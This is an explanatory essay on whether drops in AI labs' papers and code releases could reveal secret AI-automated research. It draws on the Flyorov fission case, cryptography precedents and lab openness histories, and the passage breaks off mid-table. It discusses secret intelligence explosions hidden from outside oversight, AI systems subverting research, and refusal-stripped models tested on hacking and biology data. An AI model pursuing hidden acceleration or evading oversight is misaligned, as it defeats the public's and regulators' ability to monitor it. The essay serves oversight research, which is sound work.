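# Falling publication and code-release output as a sign of secret research acceleration at AI labs

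## What is the proposed signal, and what is it supposed to reveal?

A fall in public research output is a possible sign that a frontier lab has secretly begun to speed up its own research. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All of them release some of their research as papers, code or downloadable models. The reasoning is that if AI systems took over much of the research at one of these labs, the lab would have more to hide and fewer people with time to write, so it would release less. An outsider who tracked these releases might notice the drop before the lab announced anything.

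In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference when he took the disappearance of Western papers on nuclear fission as evidence of a secret bomb project. The inference is much less clear for AI, because frontier labs were already withholding much of their work, for commercial and safety reasons, before their models could do any research worth hiding.

### The loop, and why outsiders might miss it

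Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering that people did before. It comes in degrees. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject with people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. According to the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), labs were already using models to write and debug code, filter training data and grade other models' answers. One lab employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built by hand.

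Once each model helps in this way to build a better one, the company has an internal research loop, which can run without anyone outside the company using the models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be deployed externally.

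Some people think such a loop could keep speeding up. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 of the "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than a person. In a hypothetical software-only intelligence explosion, the acceleration would come from better algorithms alone, without more or better chips. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware, and the improved models then find the next improvement sooner. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months, the next six, the one after that three, and so on, then any number of doublings fits inside two years, until some limit stops the process. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last despite the improved models, progress slows down even in a fully automated lab.

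Toner and colleagues call these outcomes explosion and fizzle. They also describe a case that follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the last tenth at human speed, research would go only ten times faster. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about which of these to expect, though most accepted that an explosion was possible.

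An intelligence explosion that depended on new hardware would be hard to miss, since it would need chip factories, power stations and data centres. One driven by software can start on the chips a lab already has. Copies of an automated researcher can work in parallel and around the clock as long as they have chips to run on, and a lab can free up chips by serving customers less. From outside, a data centre running research agents looks much the same as one serving a chatbot. The process also doesn't require a product launch, because its immediate output is the next internal model. Toner and colleagues warn that enormous acceleration could happen "in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects" until the resulting systems begin to operate outside.

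An observer who correctly detected research automation at a lab would still not know whether the lab was accelerating, let alone whether it was heading for an explosion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that more automation may be needed just to keep AI progress at its current pace.

### What labs make public

Research output is the part of a lab's research that it makes public. It comes in several forms, which do not all provide the same information.

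| Kind of output | What it ordinarily shows |
|---|---|
| Preprint: a paper that researchers post publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review | What a team has been working on and who was on it, often soon after the work is done |
| Conference paper | Work that outside reviewers accepted, with a delay of months between submission and meeting |
| Technical report or model report | The abilities and test results of one model, and sometimes how the lab trained it |
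| Code | How a method works, in enough detail for others to run it |
| Open weights: a model whose trained parameters anyone can download | The capability itself, which outsiders can test and build on |

Model reports reveal less about research automation than they seem to, even if they look like the most useful of these for an observer. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the reports cover individual models at the moment of public release. They don't cover how the company organises its research or how much of that research it has handed to AI. A company may publish no report at all on a model it never releases.

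The baseline is the research output one would expect of a lab if nothing unusual were happening. The release share is the fraction of its publishable research that the lab makes public. Output is the amount of publishable research multiplied by the release share, and outsiders see only the output. Suppose a lab finishes 100 publishable projects in a year and releases 30. If automation doubles the work to 200 projects and the lab still releases 30, its release share has halved from 30% to 15%, but its output has not changed. Output would fall only if the release share shrank by a larger factor than the amount of research grew.

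### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the inference from fewer papers to a hidden loop has four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. A working loop makes secrecy more valuable to the lab, or diverts its staff. A paper on training methods that once gave away a small advantage might now help a rival start a loop of its own, and researchers who spend their days directing agents have less time to write anything up. Against this, the same AI systems can also draft papers. Would research automation make a lab publish less, or more?
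2. The lab's output falls below its baseline. For that to mean anything there must be a baseline, which depends on how open the labs were in the first place and why they cut back.
3. Outsiders see the fall. Here it matters how far anyone can trust the publication counts, how large a drop would stand out from ordinary ups and downs, and how soon.
4. Outsiders infer the loop. How far a drop should change their belief depends on how often labs go quiet for other reasons.

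Flyorov's case is a test of the whole chain, and so is the public record of 2026, when outside evaluators reported acceleration at Anthropic. Even with generous odds the chain is leaky. If a loop had a 70% chance of giving a lab a strong enough reason to publish less, that reason had a 70% chance of pulling the count down, and outsiders had a 70% chance of noticing, then only about a third of loops would ever produce a visible signal. (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

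### Would a lab keep such models to itself?

The first step rests on a guess about what companies would want, and interviews with AI researchers provide some evidence about this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs, four formerly at one, and nine in universities. Of the 25, 17 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments.

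That figure calls for some caution. On the more specific question of what labs would do with models able to speed up AI research, 20 interviewees gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. The looser wording of the first finding ("increasingly") may explain the difference. The sample was also not random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through the interviewers' own contacts and other participants' recommendations. I would expect such a study to show little more than that a majority leaned towards secrecy, with plenty of dissent.

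The interviewees gave reasons both for and against expecting secrecy. Twelve mentioned that labs would want to keep an advantage over competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, because chips that serve the public cannot do research at the same time. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security. Against secrecy, ten pointed to labs' need for money. One of them, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because labs must keep raising billions from investors who want to see revenue. Three doubted that a lab could keep its secrets at all, given leaks, espionage and staff who change employers.

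A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, adds other motives for secrecy. A company might hide its progress to avoid provoking rivals into racing harder, or because it fears that its government would shut it down or take it over. Automation would also make the secret easier to keep, since a company can monitor AI workers completely and erase their memories. The post still rates a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely".

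All of this concerns models, but the proposed signal concerns papers and code. A lab could keep its best model in-house and still publish about safety, or sell the model to everyone and publish nothing about how it works. When Field and colleagues asked what milestones might indicate rapid acceleration, two interviewees named companies deciding to keep models internal. The milestones in the study's appendix include task length, code generation and competition results, but not a drop in publications.

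### Why anyone would want so indirect a sign

Better measures have been proposed. Toner and colleagues list seven indicators from inside companies. Two concern resources: how a lab divides its research spending among staff, computing and AI tools, and whom it hires or lays off. Two concern the work: the size and sophistication of the tasks the lab delegates to AI, and the kinds of task that remain for people. The other three are the gap between the lab's internal and released models, direct measurements of research progress (for instance, how much less computing a given training result now needs), and researchers' own impressions. Publication counts are not on the list, which is explicitly incomplete. As far as the report shows, the workshop did not reject them, but its participants, who had met to discuss this problem, gave priority to other measures.

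Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, go further and propose 14 metrics, again without a count of papers. Some are experiments, such as testing whether AI-only teams outperform teams of people and AI on research tasks. Others are staff surveys, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and logs of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research. One is a simple ratio, the capital share of research spending:

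capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

If AI systems replace researchers, money should move from salaries to computing, raising computing's share of the lab's spending. That share would also rise if the lab ran a bigger training run or if chips became more expensive, so Chan and colleagues want several metrics read together.

Most of these numbers are internal to the companies, and Toner and colleagues describe outsiders as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Companies have little incentive to collect some of the data, commercial reasons to withhold the rest, and an interest in sharing whatever will impress investors. As of January 2026, transparency rules in the European Union and California did little to get these indicators disclosed. By November 2026 labs had released many figures about their use of AI, but Pistillo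 and colleagues still found them disclosing "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". Even the most extensive independent assessment to that date left most of the decisive evidence out of its published version.

The forum post also describes problems with several other outward signs. Huge data centres are already under construction, so another would prove little. A company that replaced staff with AI could say it was cutting the team to raise its quality. An employee's announcement that the explosion had begun might sound like more hype unless it came with documents.

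Chan and colleagues name two of their metrics as feasible starting points for third parties: the number of researchers at a lab, which sites such as LinkedIn partly reveal, and how the lab divides its computing, which analysts can estimate roughly from spending. But headcount may stay high or even grow as long as some essential part of the work still needs people, and spending estimates cannot show in any detail what the chips are doing. Outsiders could also count a lab's publications. They could do this without anyone's permission, cover many past years, and include foreign labs that are not subject to domestic disclosure laws. However, a lab that knew outsiders were counting could easily defeat the measure by steadily publishing harmless papers.

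## Has scientific silence exposed a secret programme before?

Scientific silence has exposed a secret programme at least once. In 1942, Flyorov correctly inferred an American bomb project from the absence of fission papers. The case is a weaker precedent than it seems, however, because American physicists stopped publishing well before their government had a serious bomb project, and Soviet spies had already sent Moscow much better evidence by the time Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

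### How the fission papers disappeared

Around the end of 1938, physicists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released enough new neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised his proposal again in New York in January 1939.

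By March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and his friends tried to arrange a pact by telegram. Authors would still send their papers to journals to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington supported the plan. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important American physics papers.

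The Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot, refused to join the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it, and they doubted that every laboratory would stick to it. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. Because of a mistaken news release, they believed that an American group had already published the key result. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and it set off officially supported research in Britain and Germany.

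When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain started to withhold work on fission and anything else of possible military use. American physicists mostly kept publishing, and their government declined to stop them. In April 1940, an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Physicists at first withheld fission research case by case. Szilard held back his paper on reactor design. Columbia kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that neutrons would turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Then, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's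 process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already found a way to prevent this. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and that June he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee passed the papers around by mail, released those it thought harmless and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without the government taking part.

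### What Flyorov saw

In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, a process they called spontaneous fission. The *Physical Review* published a short notice of the discovery that summer, so American physicists could easily have read about it. Other laboratories would normally reply to such a result and try to repeat it.

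The German invasion in June 1941 ended most Soviet nuclear research. Flyorov joined the air force and trained to service bombers, but he kept pressing for the work to resume and got permission to travel to Kazan to make his case to senior scientists. In early 1942 he looked through American journals for responses to his discovery.

He found none, but accounts differ on what else was missing. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign publications, where they had appeared regularly before the war. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb project, wrote in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that no new papers about nuclear physics were appearing in American journals at all. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, gave a narrower account, in a remark recorded by the American physicist Herbert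 York and reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books. He named "the complete lack of any American response" to spontaneous fission as one reason the Soviets became convinced. The silence cannot have been total, since Breit's committee was still releasing papers it considered harmless.

Prominent nuclear physicists had also largely disappeared from the journals, so they had not simply moved to other subjects. Papers in other areas of physics continued to appear.

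Flyorov concluded from this that the Americans had made fission research secret because they were building a bomb. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, proposing a meeting on nuclear research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning to Stalin that if the West got the bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work.

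Flyorov was right that fission research had become secret, but the missing papers were weaker evidence of a bomb project. Breit's committee began withholding papers in mid-1940 because physicists feared that a bomb might be possible. The American government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing at the time, and President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to go ahead and explore a bomb until October 1941. Someone who read the same journals in the autumn of 1940 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have been more than a year early. By the time Flyorov looked, a project did exist.

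Observers could also learn very little from the gap in the journals about a project's size or progress. German physicists had stopped publishing on fission as well, yet Germany essentially decided in 1942 not to go ahead with a bomb, and its project probably never involved more than about 1,000 people. The Americans later had the same difficulty with the Soviet programme. David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) recounts that American estimates of when Moscow would have a bomb differed widely. The United States learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from a long-range detection system that was ready only just in time.

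### The letter and the spies

There is little evidence for the popular story that Stalin read Flyorov's letter and ordered a bomb. Nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the museum's profile of Flyorov, and Peierls doubted that it would have made a difference by itself.

Soviet intelligence had far more detailed information. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and described a way to produce it. Holloway, whose book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history, believes that the British official John Cairncross passed the report to the Soviets. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, about six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

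Nothing happened, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, gives two reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might take three years to build was not a priority. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the report was disinformation, because what his British agents sent him seemed too good to be true. Then information about German work on a bomb reached Stalin by a different route. On 28 September 1942 he signed a directive, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, setting up a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway does not give Flyorov's letter as a reason for the decision.

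Other historians also credit espionage, though they disagree about whose initiative mattered. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists to secret reports on British and American work. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of Holloway's book, argues that Beria was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942.

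The best case for Flyorov's influence rests on a different letter, to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort. Kaftanov confirmed receiving it, and in September 1942 he and Ioffe proposed restarting nuclear research. So the gap in the journals may have helped persuade one well-placed official. It's hard to be more definite, because Russian scientists and intelligence veterans spent much of the 1990s in what Holloway calls a "bitter dispute" over who deserved credit for the bomb, and both groups had reasons to favour their own version.

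Information from both spies and scientists created little urgency in the Soviet Union. Its atomic bomb project stayed small until August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima led Stalin to give it the highest priority.

The missing papers might have been most useful as a check on the intelligence from spies. Beria worried that the British had planted the MAUD report. Getting most of a country's nuclear physicists to stop publishing for years as part of a hoax would be far harder than producing a false document, so Flyorov's observation was independent support for the agents' reports. But Flyorov had no access to the intelligence, and the government did not mention it to the scientists it consulted in 1942. None of these accounts describes anyone connecting the missing papers with the intelligence.

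The American physicists gained much more from the censorship than they lost by revealing that they had a secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments in 1940 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Flyorov could infer from the silence that a secret existed, but not that carbon would work in a reactor. A company might reasonably decide to hide a research method even if its silence reveals that it is hiding something.

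### What made the inference sound

Flyorov's reasoning was good even if its influence was small. Several features of the situation helped him, and most of them are uncommon:

- The baseline was high and recent. Turner had reviewed about a hundred papers on fission from the first year after its discovery. A fall from that level to almost nothing within months could hardly be chance.
- The topic was narrow. A count of all American physics papers would have hidden the change, since other fields went on publishing. Flyorov was also an expert in the topic, and he was waiting for replies to one particular result.
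- The authors were known by name, and they stopped at about the same time. Had they merely lost interest in uranium, they would have turned up elsewhere in the journals.
- There were few innocent explanations. Fission was new, exciting and far from exhausted, and physicists had no ordinary commercial reason to hide their work on it. The journals were still arriving, so the war had not simply cut off the post.

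American silence on nuclear fission was more conspicuous in 1940, when the United States was neutral and its scientists generally published openly, than in 1942, when Flyorov checked the journals. By then the country was at war and many of its physicists had moved to radar work, so some of those who had stopped publishing were not working on a bomb.

The known cases also probably make the method look more reliable than it is. People retell the story of Flyorov because he was right. Someone who wrongly inferred a secret programme from a quiet journal would have left little trace, and a secret that nobody noticed becomes known only if the people who kept it eventually reveal it, as happened with two discoveries in cryptography.

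### Two discoveries that left no visible gap

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography several years before anyone published it. Older ciphers require two people to agree on a secret key before they can exchange messages safely. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in an internal report in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related one in 1974.

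Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised essentially the method that Cocks had found. GCHQ did not make its work public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Diffie had heard rumours of it much earlier and visited Ellis in 1982, but the rumours came through personal contacts.

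Monitoring journals would not have revealed any of this. GCHQ did not publish its cryptographic research, so its output could not fall when it discovered something important, and its publications looked the same for more than two decades afterwards. Cocks had no established publication record in the subject, so nobody could have noticed him stop publishing.

IBM is a closer parallel to an AI company because it published a lot of research. In the early 1970s it designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack on such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences carry through to the output. Some output differences occur more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the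 key. IBM designed the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble small blocks of data, to resist the attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, it kept the attack and its design criteria secret.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. They found that the US government's cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, confirmed in the company's research journal that IBM had known about the attack since about 1974.

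During those years IBM researchers published on computing, physics, mathematics and cryptography itself, and withholding one technique made no visible difference to the total. Outsiders did notice that the company would not explain how it had chosen the cipher's tables, and some suspected that the National Security Agency had planted a secret weakness in them. They were wrong, since the designers had chosen the tables to make the cipher stronger.

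Almost all of these conditions are less favourable to someone observing an AI lab than they were to someone observing American physics in 1940. The lab's baseline of publication is already low, for reasons unrelated to automation. Automation is also too broad a topic to have its own set of papers that could stop appearing. If a lab keeps a better training method to itself, the gap looks the same whether people or AI systems found it. Tracking named researchers is more promising, because many at these companies have long publication records, and an outsider could check whether a whole team had stopped publishing while still employed there. But researchers change jobs, and competition or a busy product schedule can also stop a team from publishing. IBM is probably the closest of the three precedents, because a lab could go on publishing about safety, biology or older models while leaving out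 the one result that mattered.

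## How open were the frontier labs, and why did they cut back?

Until the early 2020s, frontier labs published far more of their research than most companies do. In 2017, for example, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read and copy. Starting in 2019, the labs became more secretive in several steps, mostly to stop competitors from using their ideas and sometimes to prevent misuse. The main restrictions on papers date from before AI systems could do much research, so secret research acceleration by AI can't explain them.

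Each new policy also changed the baseline an outsider would have to use to measure a fall in output. Some changes increased openness, as when OpenAI and Meta both resumed releasing the weights of their language models after having stopped.

### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code because people might use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead.

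GPT-2 could not have automated any research. By OpenAI's account, it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also restricted it only temporarily, releasing larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The lasting change came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report covers the model's abilities, limitations and safety, but omits its size and architecture, the hardware and computing used to train it, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The stated reasons are "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI was now selling access to a model without describing how it had built it, whereas in 2019 it had described how it built a model that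 the public could not use. A count of technical reports would not show this change, because OpenAI still published one.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by releasing the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the number of layers and parameters in each, details that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. To see how much damage an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model, with refusals removed, on biology and hacking data. These versions did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules class as high risk, which contributed to its decision to release the models.

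OpenAI said it wanted to help developers, researchers and organisations with small budgets, and to spread AI built in the United States. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that year that the company was on the "wrong side of history" about open models. But the larger gpt-oss model only roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time. Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps".

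A lab can look very active while revealing little about its methods. OpenAI's release page, for example, lists five announcements between 22 September and 4 November 2026, including several versions of GPT-6. OpenAI labels these as products and files its research publications separately.

Two episodes that year show how a finished model can remain internal for reasons unrelated to hiding an automated research loop. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July only after a review by the US government. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, it was the first American frontier model to go through such a process. In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected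 systems without a person guiding each step, so the company's rules required stronger safeguards. Both episodes could widen the gap between a lab's internal and released models, which the CSET workshop proposed as one indicator of research automation.

### Google

Google's first known restriction on publishing came three months after ChatGPT launched. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, Dean told staff that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. From then on, researchers would share a paper only after Google had turned the work into a product. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces part of the article.

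If an outsider had noticed Google's language-model researchers publishing less that spring and had reasoned as Flyorov did, they would have been right that Google was keeping its work secret. But Google was doing so because a competitor had overtaken it, not because it had a secret lead.

A second set of restrictions became public in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main findings. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Vetting had also become tougher, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules.

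Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These accounts come from anonymous staff, some of whom had left and may have had grievances. However, DeepMind defended the changes and did not deny them, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, which paraphrases its reply. DeepMind said the process saved researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

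Both claims could be true, because the embargo covered only one part of DeepMind's research. In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, said the policy marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would still release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. Yet in September 2026, according to Fortune, DeepMind published predictions for the effects of all nine billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome. So DeepMind's total number of publications could stay high even if it had almost stopped publishing papers about how to build better language models.

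DeepMind's biology research changed for a different reason. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Over the previous year, most of the original authors had moved to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science group, said it had concentrated on single grand challenges for nine years, and that "the strategy has evolved". It was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

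This case shows a weakness in tracking named researchers. Anyone following the AlphaFold researchers could have seen the group scatter within about a year, while many of its members still worked at DeepMind. Automation was part of the reason, but DeepMind discussed the new strategy openly. It hoped to automate science in general, and there was no sign that its own AI research had already sped up.

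A fall in DeepMind's output in 2026 could easily have been a sign of trouble. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes DeepMind as having fallen behind in coding and repeatedly missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. One engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time. In August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left. Google disputed parts of this account, including the claim that power was moving from London to California. Still, researchers working 60-hour weeks to catch up have little time to write papers, and several of those who left, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, went to Anthropic.

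### Meta

Meta was the most open of the large American labs for about a decade. Its research group FAIR, which Yann LeCun co-founded in 2013, produced the widely used programming library PyTorch, and Meta let people download its Llama language models. But as heise's *FAIR* points out, Meta gave no information on Llama's training data, so the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, did not accept them as open source.

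In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the risks of superintelligence meant the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). That autumn, The Information reported that FAIR's papers now had to go through an additional review before publication. Meta was also pushing the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. LeCun was so unhappy about the changes that he talked to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The statement is consistent with the report, since a review can delay or discourage papers without forbidding any.

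In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster, an explanation that a lab replacing researchers with AI might also give. But Meta was replacing one research organisation with another. It was paying enormous sums to recruit researchers for a new group, and its latest Llama models had fallen well behind its rivals'. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

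The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with its weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta intended to open versions of the new models later, after removing some proprietary parts and checking for new safety risks, but would keep some of the largest models closed.

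Meta largely kept to this plan:

- On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Zuckerberg also promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's board gained the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.
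- In early September it released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to open it.
- On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explained that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, and that open releases help safety research. It had given this version extra safety training.

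By October, though, Meta had better models than the one it gave away. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2. A few days before its release, Meta had unveiled the much stronger Muse Wonder models, which are closed. The licence for Muse Spark Open also has conditions, such as requiring a company that earns more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products. A count of downloadable models would have shown Meta becoming more open in late 2026, even though its best work remained private.

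### Anthropic

Anthropic was never very open about its capabilities research, so it had little openness to cut back. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all co-written OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also finished a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

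Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research, including work on how to align models with human intentions and on how models work internally. It argues that other developers need this work too. The company also benefits from keeping its training methods private, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its policy comes from principle and how much from self-interest.

Either way, Anthropic is in much the same position as GCHQ. It never published its capabilities research, so it has no such output to cut back. Anthropic's safety papers could become rarer, but that would more directly reflect how many people it assigns to safety or how much time they have to write.

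### DeepSeek, a more open developer

Several Chinese companies stayed open longer than their American rivals, though Alibaba kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking of the most capable models on 1 September, in which closed models hold the first four places and open models the next four.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has released its main models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It has also described its methods in unusual detail. In its January 2025 paper on its R1 model, it explained how to train a model to reason, when OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained its own reasoning models.

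On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy, which for the first time specifies when it would withhold weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but now requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for making it downloadable. DeepSeek tests each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For a planned open release it runs the tests without the protections of its online service, because those protections don't come with the weights. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), describes three levels of risk, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each danger:

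| Level | Result of the tests | Condition for releasing weights |
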